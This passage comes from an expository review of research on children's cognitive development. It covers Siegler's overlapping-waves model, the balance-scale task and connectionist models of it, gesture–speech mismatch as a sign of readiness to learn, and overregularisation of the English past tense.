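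The fit was also imperfect. De Bordes and colleagues had to drop one of the ten explanations and allow two others to be related. Even then, one measure of misfit was 0.076, above their 0.05 threshold for a good fit. They acknowledge that they cannot strictly test the order of the strategies with this model, because they built that order into it.

### How many strategies are there?

To apply the overlapping-waves model, researchers must count a child's strategies, and the count can depend on whether they look at behaviour or at what produces it. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, describes a study of German second graders who solved problems such as 18 + 16 − 16, where a child can answer "18" without calculating. The researchers used the children's explanations, solution times and visible behaviour to identify five strategies. One was an "unconscious shortcut", in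 which a child answered within four seconds but claimed to have done the calculation.

Siegler and Araya then extended SCADS to reproduce these results, and found that two procedures were enough. The program either calculates the answer or uses the shortcut, and the other three patterns appear when the shortcut interrupts the calculation at different points. The five waves in a graph of the children's behaviour might therefore come from only two competing procedures.

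The same study shows how sudden and gradual change can occur together. Answers took an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before a child first used the unconscious shortcut, and less than three seconds on the first trial with it. Part of this drop comes from the definition, since an answer counted as a shortcut only if it took four seconds or less. Once children used the shortcut consciously, those who had practised only on problems of this type kept using it for the rest of the session. A week later, fewer than 35% of them used it on each of the first four problems, but more than 90% were using it again by the end of that session.

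Researchers also disagree about whether retrieval is a separate strategy in older children and adults. For decades, most believed that people over about 10 retrieve the answers to small additions from memory. Thevenot, Barrouillet and colleagues (2016), in *Ten-year-old children strategies in mental addition*, propose instead that children of that age may still be counting, very fast and without being aware of it. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, examine why people might mistake such counting for retrieval. Other researchers find the evidence unconvincing, and Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, still describe the debate as heated. If Thevenot and colleagues are right, at least part of the apparent shift from counting to retrieval is children counting faster.

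Both processes may operate at once. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a simulation in which counting speeds up with practice while memory for the answers strengthens, and the program uses whichever strategy it estimates will be quicker. The researchers tested it on adults who spent three weeks learning "alphabet arithmetic", in which A + 3 is D. Both strategies were still in use at the end, and the balance between them depended on the size and structure of the problems. This supports Siegler's claim that strategies coexist, though the evidence comes from adults learning an artificial task.

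### What waves can and cannot rule out

A graph with overlapping waves is weak evidence against stages. Boom notes that the statistical model's assumptions are compatible with many stage theories. He also plots data from Colby and colleagues' long-term study of moral reasoning, in which the percentages for five stages rise and fall with age much as those for Siegler's strategies do.

The waves also describe a change without explaining it. ASCM and SCADS do include causes, and researchers can test them by measuring the speed and accuracy of a child's strategies on some problems, then using those measurements to predict which strategies the child will choose on others. This partly meets the demand for an independently measured cause. But Siegler and Araya had to add several mechanisms to SCADS, including priming and forgetting, before it could handle problems like 18 + 16 − 16, so it is unclear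 how much of the explanation would apply to conservation or science.

Waves could also form if, as neo-Piagetian psychologists propose, there is a ceiling on the number of ideas a child can handle at once, and it rises with age. A demanding strategy might become possible at 6 and then slowly become more common while the child keeps using easier ones. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026), a study of how several reasoning abilities develop together, found more support for overlap and shifting dominance than for a succession of isolated stages. But at ages 5 to 8, working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) was one of the two measures most closely tied to change in the others, which we might also expect if there is a ceiling.

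Researchers could help separate these explanations by looking at the most advanced strategy a child ever uses on each of several tasks, rather than the most common one. If there is a ceiling, strategies that require the same number of ideas should become possible for a given child at about the same age, and practice should not get the child past that limit. The overlapping-waves model makes no prediction about this.

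The claim that children have several strategies at once would be refuted if trial-by-trial records in many areas showed children relying on one strategy for a long time and then replacing it within a few trials. Van der Maas and Molenaar's results on conservation of liquid come fairly close to this pattern. But the theory is only that people "typically" have several strategies, so a few such cases would limit its scope without refuting it, unless its supporters say in advance where it should apply.

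The other claims are easier to test. Children would not be choosing adaptively if they varied their strategies but used each one no more often on the problems it suits than on others. It would be evidence against SCADS if children often tried illegitimate strategies, or if a second task that occupied their attention did not delay their discoveries.

*The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition* (2026), a three-year study, offers a recent test. In the first session in which they used their fingers, 89 of 142 children used only one finger strategy. Their strategies may have varied more than this suggests, because the count leaves out problems they solved without fingers. The way children stopped using their fingers fits less well with a single ordered sequence. Of the 70 who stopped during the study, 31 were counting on just before they stopped, but 28 were still using a "modelling"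 strategy, in which the fingers stand for both numbers. Siegler's model allows such different routes, but they are harder to fit on the single scale of the statistical version.

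## The balance-scale task as a test of stages, waves and networks

Researchers can learn how children add small numbers by asking them or watching their fingers. For the balance-scale task, Siegler found a way to infer a child's strategy from the child's answers alone. When he published the method in 1976, twenty years before *Emerging Minds*, he described each child as following a single rule. Other psychologists have since used the task to argue that children change rules suddenly, that they mix rules, or that they follow no rules.

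The balance-scale task comes from Piaget and Inhelder. A beam has evenly spaced pegs on either side of a pivot. The experimenter puts identical weights on one peg on each side while a pin holds the beam still. The child predicts whether the beam would tip left, tip right or balance if someone removed the pin. The side with the larger torque (the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the pivot) goes down.

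### One problem under four rules

Suppose there are three weights on the second peg to the left of the fulcrum and two on the fourth peg to the right. Siegler's four rules apply to this problem as follows.

- Rule I compares only the weights. Three is more than two, so the left side goes down.
- Rule II considers distance only if the weights are equal. They are not, so the answer is again left.
- Rule III always considers both. Here the weights favour the left and the distances favour the right, so the child muddles through, which Siegler treated as guessing.
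- Rule IV compares 3 × 2 = 6 with 2 × 4 = 8 and correctly answers right.

This problem does not distinguish Rule I from Rule II, but a problem with three weights on the second peg on the left and three on the fourth peg on the right does. A child using Rule I says that the beam will balance, while a child using Rule II says that the right side will go down. Siegler therefore used six types of problem, for which each rule predicts a different set of scores.

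| Type of problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance: both sides identical | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight: only the weights differ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance: only the distances differ | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict, heavier side goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, more distant side goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
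| Conflict, beam balances | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

A child who advances from Rule II to Rule III should get worse at conflict problems in which the heavier side goes down. We would not expect this if children merely became more accurate with age.

McClelland and Jenkins (1991) report in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* that Siegler gave children of several ages and young adults 24 problems, four of each type, without telling them whether they were right. He credited a participant with a rule if about five-sixths of their answers matched it. Excluding the youngest children, about 90% of participants fitted one of the four rules. Children up to about 7 typically used Rule I, and college students typically used Rule III or IV, though many students could not state the torque principle.

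Siegler found the same four rules on other tasks that require multiplying two quantities. But a child might use Rule III on one task, Rule I on another and Rule IV on a third. So even if the rules are stages, they fail the test of concurrence across tasks.

### Testing for separate groups

Siegler's cut-off was arbitrary, since a stricter one would have left more children without a rule. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, replaced it with a statistical method. Latent class analysis assumes that the children belong to a few hidden groups, and that everyone in a group has the same chance of getting a given problem right. On this assumption,

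share of children giving a set of answers = sum over the groups of (share of children in the group × chance that a member gives those answers)

A computer program finds the group sizes and chances that best reproduce the answers. Researchers repeat this for different numbers of groups and keep the simplest version that fits well. These are the groups that Jansen and van der Maas estimated in a later study, with each group's chance of being right:

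| Group | Share of children | Distance problem | Weight problem | Conflict, heavier side down | Conflict, more distant side down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule I | 52% | 2% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Rule II | 39% | 90% | 98% | 75% | 25% |
| Neither | 9% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The test had three distance problems and one of each other type. With these figures, a child who gets only the weight problem and the first kind of conflict problem right has an over 99% probability of belonging to the Rule I group. If the child also gets one distance problem right, the probability is still about 82%, because the analysis treats the extra right answer as a probable slip. But the child could instead be starting to notice distance.

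*Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) reviews the findings of these analyses. The groups mostly matched Siegler's rules, but many children of 11 and over used other methods, such as adding weight and distance. With three weights on the third peg against five on the first, adding gives 6 on both sides and predicts a balance, although the torques are 9 and 5. Children used Rule I and these adding methods consistently from one part of a test to the next. Rule II users sometimes switched to Rule III, and Rule III users switched among several methods. Rule II users also took surprisingly long over conflict problems, although their rule only requires comparing the weights.

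Results like these are compatible with Siegler's later view that strategies coexist. In *Classes in the balance*, Boom and Ter Laak (2007) also examined the task with latent class analysis. De Bordes and colleagues draw on that study to argue that variability is intrinsic to learning, and that researchers should model it rather than dismiss it as measurement error.

### The move from Rule I to Rule II

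Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, investigated whether children change rules suddenly. They looked for a set of signs that van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise cognitive development*, had derived from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how a small, smooth change in one quantity can cause a sudden change in another. In the first of two experiments, they tested 314 children aged 6 to 10.

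The test included a series of nine distance problems with equal weights on the two sides. The weights on the left stayed on the first peg. Those on the right started on the second peg, moved outwards one peg at a time to the sixth, and then moved back. The large differences in distance were meant to make some Rule I children notice distance for the first time. Nobody told the children whether they were right.

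Twenty-six children began to answer correctly as the difference grew and stayed correct to the end, a pattern the researchers called a sudden jump. Seven showed hysteresis: they went back to wrong answers only when the difference was smaller than the one at which they had started answering correctly. Another 11 switched at the same difference in both directions, as we would expect if they simply found large differences easier to notice. In a control series, where only the shade of the weights changed, nine children made a sudden jump and none showed hysteresis.

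Scores on the distance problems also clustered at the low and high ends. Jansen and van der Maas found four of the five signs they looked for and concluded that the transition is discontinuous. Hysteresis was their most important evidence, but it came from about 2% of the children.

Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser then tried to cause the change in 420 children. Of those who started with Rule I and saw distance problems with a growing difference, 46% moved to Rule II, whether or not they saw the beam tip. In a control group that did not see it tip, only 6% did. Across all the groups, 35 children moved from Rule I to Rule II, and 29 of them were still using Rule II two weeks later. Rule II children often moved to Rule III after seeing that they had been wrong, but 19 of the 23 who did so were back at Rule II two weeks later.

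So the first transition is easy to trigger and mostly permanent. The second looks more like children dropping a method when it fails and going back to it when nobody corrects them.

Schapiro and McClelland (2009) reanalyzed the 2001 data in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task* and found signs of gradual change. Among children who got only one problem right on the relevant part of the first test and then improved, 57% had a score on the second test between those expected from Rule I and Rule II.

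They also showed that the latent class results depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Rule II had seemed to fall from 39% to 32% between the two tests, even though more children were solving distance problems. But the analyses of the two tests had defined the groups differently. When the first test's groups were used for both tests, Rule II rose from 39% to 50%.

### McClelland's network

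McClelland (1989) trained a small neural network on the task without giving it any rules. The network has 20 input units, one for each possible number of weights (one to five) and each possible distance (one to five) on each side. Our example would turn on four of them, the units for three weights and the second peg on the left and those for two weights and the fourth peg on the right. Nothing in the input indicates that three is more than two, so the network has to learn that.

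The inputs feed four hidden units, two of which receive only weights and two only distances. All four feed two output units, one for each side of the scale. If one output exceeds the other by more than 0.333, the program records the side with the larger output as going down. Otherwise it records "balance".

There are 625 possible problems. McClelland listed those with equal distances 5 times in one version of the training set and 10 times in another, and listed every other problem once. In the second version, distance was irrelevant in 71% of the examples. He intended the repetition to represent the greater experience that he assumed children have with weight. After each round of 100 problems, the training program changed the connections slightly to reduce the error, and McClelland gave the network a 24-problem test based on Siegler's.

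The network answered "balance" to everything for about ten rounds of training. It then used Rule I for a long period and Rule II for a short one before reaching Rule III and, at times, Rule IV. After that first period, it met Siegler's standard for one of the rules on 85% of tests, close to the children's 90%. But it never fully mastered Rule IV, and it sometimes favoured one side of the beam for no reason, which children rarely do.

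The small changes in the connections produced long plateaus for two reasons. First, learning about distance started slowly. The training program changes each connection in proportion to its effect on the answer, and a connection into a hidden unit has little effect while the connections out of that unit are weak. Progress speeds up as both sets grow stronger. Second, the cut-off hid the early progress, because the program recorded "balance" until the gap between the outputs passed 0.333.

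McClelland and Jenkins acknowledge that these results depend on two design choices. If weight and distance varied equally often, the network would learn about both at the same rate. If the hidden units processed the two together, the stages would be much less clear. The network shows that gradual learning can produce Siegler's sequence, but McClelland's choice of examples made weight come first.

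### Whether the network makes real transitions

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, trained the same kind of network, applied tests from catastrophe theory, and found no evidence of stage transitions. In a second simulation, the network seemed to learn which response went with which stimulus without learning a rule that connected them. Jansen and van der Maas applied latent class analysis to the network's answers and could not sort them into rules, although the answers had passed Siegler's scoring.

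Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, tried a different design, in which networks add hidden units as they learn. They reported a better fit to children's behaviour than earlier models. Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, examined such networks with latent class analysis. They found groups matching Rule I, Rule II and the adding method, but also rules that nobody has found in people.

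Shultz and Takane replied that Siegler's scoring had advantages over latent class analysis. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen answered in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* that Siegler's scoring is like a very restricted latent class analysis, and that networks have trouble with balance problems, which children find easy.

Schapiro and McClelland repeated the 2001 experiment on McClelland's original network and found the clustered scores but no jumps or hysteresis. The network could not have jumped mid-test because its connections were fixed during testing. They therefore added noise and let the network adjust how much attention it gave to weight and to distance. For example, if its outputs were 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right, the program recorded "left side down" and then, without using the correct answer, adjusted attention to bring the outputs closer to 1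 and 0.

| Pattern in the distance series | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Same switching point in both directions | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

Although the extended network made only graded adjustments, it produced hysteresis about as often as children did. Hysteresis therefore cannot show that a child has switched from one explicit rule to another. Catastrophe theory never depended on such a switch, because it describes how smooth causes produce sudden changes.

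The network's biggest weakness is that it changes less abruptly than children do. Of the children who improved from a score of one, 37% went straight to four, the score expected from Rule II, compared with 11% of the network's tests. Eleven children jumped only when the difference in distance reached four or five pegs, and the network never jumped that late. Schapiro and McClelland tried several other extensions and kept the one that best fitted these data, so the close match in the table is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new children would be.

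### Rule-like answers without rules

McClelland's network contains no rules, yet it passed Siegler's test for rule use about as often as children did. So a child whose answers fit Rule I may not be following it. This is also a problem for the overlapping-waves model, which assumes that children mix distinct strategies. For example, a child might say "balance" when the distances differ by one peg but answer correctly when they differ by three. In Siegler's model, this is a switch between two strategies, but the child may have a single, weak sensitivity to distance that affects the answer only when the difference is large.

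A supporter of rules then has to explain why a larger difference would trigger a different rule. Van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas (2003) offer an explanation using a rule-based computer model in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task*. In the model, a child either notices distance or does not, and a larger difference is easier to notice. The model can also produce jumps and hysteresis, though van Rijn and colleagues did not check whether it produces them as often as children do.

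Graded answers might help to decide between these explanations. Wilkening and Anderson asked people aged 9 to 20 to adjust the weight on one side until the beam would balance, and found that sensitivity to distance increased with age. But McClelland and Jenkins admit that this increase could mean either that each person relied more on distance or that more people relied on it at all.

Explicit rules are more plausible for older children and adults. McClelland and Jenkins doubt that anyone could follow Rule IV strictly without doing the multiplication. They note that people can often describe what they are doing, and that those who are sensitive to distance usually mention it. But people tend to do better on conflict problems when the torques differ by more, whereas anyone who multiplied correctly would do equally well on all of them.

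The network also suggests that a child can make progress while their answers stay the same. When Siegler showed Rule I children the outcomes of conflict problems, eight-year-olds typically moved to Rule II or III, while five-year-olds stayed at Rule I or became inconsistent. When the younger children copied an arrangement of weights, they rarely put them on the correct pegs. After Siegler taught them to notice the weights' distances from the fulcrum, they could learn from conflict problems too.

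McClelland and Jenkins gave the network extra conflict problems at two points in its Rule I period. After 20 rounds of training, these problems made its answers more random. After 40 rounds, a single pass through them moved it to Rule II. The network had answered by weight alone at both points, but inspecting its connections showed that those for distance had begun to take shape in between. Siegler's 24 problems would have given the same result both times, and they cannot distinguish a child who has just begun to use Rule I from one who is about to leave it.

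## Variability and gesture–speech mismatch as signs of readiness to learn

Before Siegler showed them how the beam tipped, his five-year-olds and eight-year-olds used the same rule, judging by weight alone. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) reports that the eight-year-olds nevertheless moved their heads in ways that suggested they had noticed how far the weights were from the fulcrum, while the five-year-olds did not. This difference hinted at which of them would learn. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues have looked for similar signs in children's hand movements.

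### When the hands and the words differ

In a gesture–speech mismatch, a child's hands convey different information from the child's words. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues give an example from a conservation task in which an experimenter pours water from a tall glass into a wide dish. One child explained her answer by saying "the dish is lower than the glass" while curving her hand into a wide C beside the dish and a narrower C beside the glass. Her words described height, but her gestures showed width. Another child also talked about height but marked the two water levels with his palm, so his gesture matched his speech.

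Older children do the same with equations such as 5 + 3 + 4 = __ + 4, where the right answer is 8. One child said "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4", which gives 12, but he pointed to all four numbers, including the 4 on the right, which fits adding everything to get 16. Both strategies are wrong, but in other mismatches the gestures show a correct one. For example, a child may say that he added all the numbers while pointing only to the 5 and the 3.

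Hearing a child say "weight" may influence how a researcher interprets the child's gestures, so researchers code speech and gesture separately. Pine, Lufkin and Messer (2004), in *More gestures than answers*, studied children balancing wooden beams on a support. They coded the speech with the picture off, then the gestures with the sound off, and compared the two. To learn what the gestures meant, they had first watched 41 children who could already balance the beams and explain how. When these children talked about distance, they swept a hand outwards from the support. When they talked about weight, they closed their fingers and moved the hand up and down over one end. Two coders agreed on 98% of a sample of these gestures, but the sample contained only explanations in which speech and gesture matched, which are probably the easiest to code.

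### Who learns from a lesson

In 1986, Church and Goldin-Meadow tested children aged 5 to 8 on conservation and then taught them. About 46% of the children often made gestures that did not match their speech, and these children were more likely to improve. Children counted as improved only if they gave a correct explanation that they had not given before the lesson. Most of the children who first put a conservation explanation into words after the lesson had already expressed it in gesture beforehand.

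In 1988, Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow followed this with a study of 37 children aged 9 and 10, none of whom could solve the equations. They taught the children that the two sides must be equal. *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?* (Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow, 1992) reports the results. Thirteen children had made gestures that did not match their speech in at least half of their six explanations. Eight of them (62%) went on to pass both a test on similar problems and a harder one with multiplication, compared with six of the other 24 (25%). Differences in age, school grade and mathematical ability did not explain the gap. But the study was small, and if one more of the mismatching children had failed, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

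Alibali and Goldin-Meadow then recorded the explanations of another group of fourth-graders throughout a series of equation problems and a lesson. Children who learned the principle tended to begin with matching explanations that were wrong, then mismatch for a period, and end with matching explanations that were right. But when Church observed children for several months without teaching them conservation, many of those who had been mismatching went back to a single wrong explanation.

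### Two ideas at once

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues used these findings to build a model of how children change their minds about a concept. They claimed that the mismatch occurs because a child in transition has two ideas active on the same problem. They also claimed that the mismatch signals to adults that the child is ready to learn, and even which idea the child is working on.

In the model, a child has one set of ideas about how to solve a problem. The child can express some of them in both words and gestures, but others only in gestures. To explain an answer, the child picks an idea from the set. If it is one that the child can put into words, the words and hands match. If not, the hands show that idea while the child finds another to talk about. This gives a simple prediction:

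chance of a match = strategies the child shows in both speech and gesture ÷ all the strategies the child shows

Suppose a child shows two strategies in both speech and gesture and a third only in gesture. The chance of a match is 2/3, so four of the child's six explanations should match. In the rival model, children pick a gestured strategy and a spoken strategy independently. This child would have three strategies to choose from in gesture and two in speech. The chance of picking the same one in both is 1/3 × 1/2 for each of the two shared strategies, or 1/3 in total, so only two of the six explanations should match.

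Goldin-Meadow and colleagues compared the two models using 58 of the fourth-graders:

| | Mostly matching | Mostly mismatching |
|---|---|---|
| What the children did | 23 | 35 |
| Predicted from one set of ideas | 20 | 38 |
| Predicted from independent choices | 10 | 48 |

The first model clearly does better, though it had an advantage because the researchers counted each child's strategies from the same six explanations that the model then predicted. Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1993), in *Modelling Learning Using Evidence from Speech and Gesture*, repeated the comparison at three points during learning. The first model fitted at all three, while the rival model did not fit at the first two.

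Children seem to express new ideas in gesture before speech. Before the lesson, 34 of the 58 children gave a correct strategy in at least one explanation. Twenty-six of them did so only in gesture, eight in both gesture and speech, and none only in speech. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues suggest that gesture comes first because hands are well suited to showing spatial relations, such as the width of a glass or the two halves of an equation. They accept that speech might come first in a subject like moral reasoning.

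This evidence comes from children's explanations of their answers, and a child might think of a second idea only when asked to explain. To test this, Goldin-Meadow and three colleagues had children solve equations while remembering a list of words. Mismatching and matching children both got almost none of the equations right, but the mismatching children remembered fewer words. They seemed to be working harder to reach the same wrong answers. A generally poorer memory probably does not explain the result, since the extra effort appeared only on the problems that the children had earlier explained with a mismatch.

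### Variety in speech alone

If having several ideas makes a child ready to learn, children who give a variety of answers or spoken explanations should also be good learners. Several older studies seemed to show this. Strauss and Langer, for example, found that children who conserved on some problems but not others were more likely to reach a good understanding after training than children who failed on all of them.

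Brainerd pointed out in 1977 that the pass marks in these studies favoured children who started closer to them. Suppose one child solves three of six problems before training and five afterwards, while another goes from none to two. If the pass mark is five, only the first child passes, though both have gained two. When Brainerd reanalysed the data by improvement, children with mixed scores had gained no more than the others. He also objected to using the same test to identify children in transition and to measure what they learned. The mismatch studies largely avoid both problems. None of the children in the 1988 study could solve the equations at the start, and the researchers classified them by their gestures.

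A mixed score can also come from a single strategy. A child who always judges the balance scale by weight gets some problems right and others wrong. Wilkinson separated children who failed the same problems every time from those who failed different ones on a second attempt. The second pattern is better evidence of competing strategies, but he did not test whether the children who showed it learned more from teaching.

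The equation study suggests why counting spoken strategies might not work. Mismatching children showed 3.4 strategies on average and matching children 2.1, but nearly all of the difference was in gesture, since both groups used about 1.6 in speech. For conservation, Church found that mismatch helped predict improvement even after controlling for the number of correct explanations a child gave in speech.

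Outside the gesture research, the best evidence that variability signals readiness to learn is still Siegler and Svetina's matrix study, in which children's errors became more varied shortly before they found the correct strategy. This finding concerns when children change, and it does not establish that a teacher could use varied errors to identify the children who will learn most.

### A failed replication and an independent one

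Stone, Webb and Mahootian (1991) looked for the same effect in 15-year-olds who were learning to test what makes a rod bend. Mismatches were common but did not reliably predict who would learn. Among the students who could not do the task at the start, 53% of those who produced mismatches succeeded after training, compared with 44% of the others.

Perry and colleagues replied that Stone's team had left out explanations without meaningful gestures. They argued that such explanations should count as evidence of a single idea, because the student has expressed only one. When they rescored their own 1988 study using Stone's method, their result disappeared too. The success rates were 53% for mismatching children and 38% for matching children, which is not a significant difference.

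This explains the disagreement but also exposes a weakness in the original result. Seven of the 37 children in the 1988 study never gestured, and Perry and colleagues had classed them as matching. Judging from the percentages under the two scoring methods, none of those seven succeeded. Without them, 62% of mismatching children and 35% of matching children succeeded, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. So part of the effect may come from a difference between children who gesture and children who don't. A child who doesn't gesture may also have two ideas but express only one.

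Their other reply was that Stone's training may have been too narrow. In an earlier experiment, Perry had taught children a procedure for solving the equations without the principle behind it. After that training, mismatching and matching children improved about equally on similar problems, and hardly any in either group could solve the harder ones. Children who are ready to understand something would plausibly benefit most from a lesson that explains it, but researchers have to say beforehand which lessons count. Otherwise they can blame the lesson for any failed prediction.

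Pine and colleagues, from a different laboratory, provided a larger test using the videotapes of Pine and Messer's balance-beam study. In that study, some children only watched an experimenter balance two beams, while others also tried to explain what they saw.

| Task | Who counts as mismatching | Mismatching children who improved or succeeded | Other children who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, ages 9–10 | Mismatch in at least half of all explanations | 62% of 13 | 25% of 24 |
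| Bending rods, age 15 | Mismatch in at least half of the explanations with meaningful gestures | 53% | 44% |
| Balance beam, ages 5–9 | At least one mismatch | 78% of 36 | About half of 63 |

The advantage was clearest among the balance-beam children who only watched. In that group, 72% of the children whose gestures and speech mismatched improved, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who also explained, the rates were 83% and 62%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Only three of the 99 children never gestured, so those three cannot account for much of this result.

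The effect therefore seems real, but it is too weak to use for deciding which children to teach. More than half of the balance-beam children who improved had shown no mismatch. Younger children may show a similar sign of readiness. *Number gestures predict learning number words* describes a study that tested 47 children of about 4 for mismatches between the number they said and the number they showed on their fingers, then trained those who knew only the first one or two number words.

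### Whether mismatch causes learning

A mismatch could help a child to learn by bringing two ideas together, or by prompting an adult to teach differently. It could also be just a symptom of readiness to learn. Some children in Alibali and Goldin-Meadow's study learned the principle without gesturing in the first test or the lesson, so a mismatch is not necessary for learning it.

Adults notice what children express in gesture. In *Assessing Knowledge Conveyed in Gesture*, Alibali, Flevares and Goldin-Meadow (1997) played videotapes of 12 children explaining equations to 20 teachers and 20 undergraduates. According to a review by Seccia and Goldin-Meadow (2024), *Gestures can help children learn mathematics*, both groups could describe strategies that children had shown only with their hands, though none of the adults had been trained to code gestures. In another study in the review, eight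 teachers watched children explain equations and then taught them one at a time. The teachers used a wider variety of strategies with children whose gestures and speech mismatched. They also produced more mismatches themselves when teaching these children, but both strategies in each mismatch were always correct.

Those children learned particularly well, but they may have been the ones who were ready to learn anyway. Singer and Goldin-Meadow therefore controlled what each child was taught. Some children heard one strategy and saw the same one in gesture, some heard one and saw a different one, and some heard two with no gestures. Children learned most when the gestures showed a different strategy from the speech, and those who heard two strategies made very little progress. In a later experiment by Congdon and colleagues, children who heard two strategies did as well as the others immediately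 after the lesson. But four weeks later, only those who had heard one strategy while seeing the other retained what they had learned.

Gesturing can also help children retain what they learn. Cook and colleagues had some children express a strategy for the equations with their hands, with or without words, while others only said it. Those who had gestured retained more after four weeks. *The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math equivalence* (2024) compared gesturing with physically acting out the solution, and the children who had gestured solved significantly more problems four weeks after the lesson.

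These experiments are good evidence that gestures in a lesson can cause learning, but weaker evidence that a child's own mismatches do, because the experimenter always supplied a correct strategy, while children's spontaneous mismatches often include at least one wrong strategy. Adults' reactions also can't explain the balance-beam result, since every child who only watched saw the same two beams balanced. For now, spontaneous mismatch is better supported as a sign of readiness than as a cause of learning.

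Goldin-Meadow and colleagues proposed a way to separate the effect of having two ideas active from the effect of expressing them in mismatched gestures. Researchers could use the word-memory task to find children who have two ideas active but do not gesture, then teach them alongside children who have two ideas active and do mismatch. If both groups learn equally well, the gestures add nothing to learning. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues expected the children who did not gesture to learn, but perhaps not as much as the others.

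### Waves, or stages with unsteady transitions

A child who talks about height while gesturing about width is using two ideas on one problem within a few seconds. This fits the overlapping-waves model well, and it is stronger evidence that ideas coexist than a switch between two trials, when the child could have changed their mind in between. But Goldin-Meadow and colleagues describe transition as a bridge between two states in which the child follows a rule, and the path from matching speech and gesture to mismatching and back looks like two stable periods with an unstable one between them.

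The stable periods may be less uniform than the path suggests. The matching children in the equation study still showed about two strategies each over only six problems. Pine and colleagues, who sorted children by how well they understood balancing, found mismatches at every level below full understanding. At one of the two levels thought to be transitional, children mismatched unusually often, but at the other, three times as many matched as mismatched. These results favour overlapping waves, but variety does increase as children approach a change, which a stage theorist would also expect.

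Mismatch offers little evidence for or against Piaget's broad stages. Perry and colleagues' fourth-graders showed gesture–speech mismatches on equations, which they were still learning, but not on conservation, which they had mastered. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues say that they do not mean a general transition from preoperational to concrete operational thought.

A stage theory limited to equations is harder to rule out, because the training studies deliberately chose children who had not yet learned the principle. To test it, researchers would need to record the speech and gestures of the same children for months before and after the change. If a child expressed a single strategy in both speech and gesture in the months before the change, and again in the months after it, mixing strategies only for a few weeks in between, that would be good evidence for a stage. Van der Maas and Molenaar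 reported sudden changes in conservation of liquid, which makes such a pattern plausible for some concepts, but they recorded only which key each child pressed.

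## The English past tense and U-shaped learning

Children in the studies described so far mostly moved from wrong answers to right ones, but many children learning the English past tense start out right and then get worse. A two-year-old says "went" and "came". Months later the same child occasionally says "goed" and "comed" as well, and these errors continue at a low rate into the school years before they fade. Psychologists call this U-shaped learning because the share of correct forms falls with age and then rises again.

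The errors are possible because English forms the past tense in two ways. Most verbs add -ed, but about 180 irregular verbs do something else, as in come/came, make/made or hit/hit. Overregularisation means adding -ed to one of these irregular verbs. Children don't hear "goed" from their parents, so they can't simply be repeating it. They also add -ed to made-up verbs. In a 1958 experiment, Jean Berko told children that a man who likes to "rick" did the same thing yesterday, and they readily said that he "ricked".

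Psychologists therefore interpret the dip as a sign that the child has learned a rule. At first the child memorises each past tense separately, so "went" is no harder than "walked". Then the child works out a rule from what the regular forms have in common and applies it too widely, producing "goed". On this reading the error is progress, because the child now has a system that younger children lack. That would be a difference in kind and a candidate for a stage, though a narrow one.

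Correction seems to contribute little to the recovery. In one conversation, a child said that a teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. An adult asked twice whether the teacher had held them, and the child eventually answered that "she holded them loosely".

### How often children say "goed"

Textbooks often described a period in which children overregularise all the time, or switch at random between right and wrong forms. To check, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, went through transcripts of children's everyday speech and calculated

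overregularisation rate = overregularised forms ÷ (overregularised forms + correct irregular forms)

The published version, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), covers 11,521 irregular past tense forms from 83 children. The median overregularization rate was 2.5%.

None of the four children had a month of near-constant error, which a low average could have hidden. If a child made no errors for 28 months and then got 96% of irregular verbs wrong for one month, the average would be only about 3%. In their worst recorded months, Adam overregularised 6% of the time, Sarah 12% and Eve 21%. Abe was the exception, with an overall rate of 23% and a worst month of 50%. Individual verbs did not go through their own short periods of error either. "Feel" was the first verb that Adam overregularised, at 2 years 11 months, and he did it again in his last transcript, at 5 years 2 months.

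Right and wrong forms of the same verb coexisted for years, much as strategies do in the overlapping-waves model. Abe said "went" 113 times, "goed" 53 times and "wented" four times. He once said that Daddy "comed" and, almost immediately afterward, that a doctor "came".

Marcus and colleagues concluded that children know all along that the irregular form has priority. Critics have objected that the overall rate of overregularising would be low for most children even if they accepted "goed" as a real alternative, and that Abe, Adam and Sarah each had substantial periods of overregularising. The average depends heavily on a few common verbs. Abe got the past tense of "say" wrong in 1% of 280 attempts and the past tense of "come" wrong in 74% of 73, so a child who uses "say" more often will look more accurate than one who uses "come" more often. The low rate rules out a period in which the regular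 ending replaces the irregular forms, but it is weaker evidence about what a child believes about the past tense of any particular verb.

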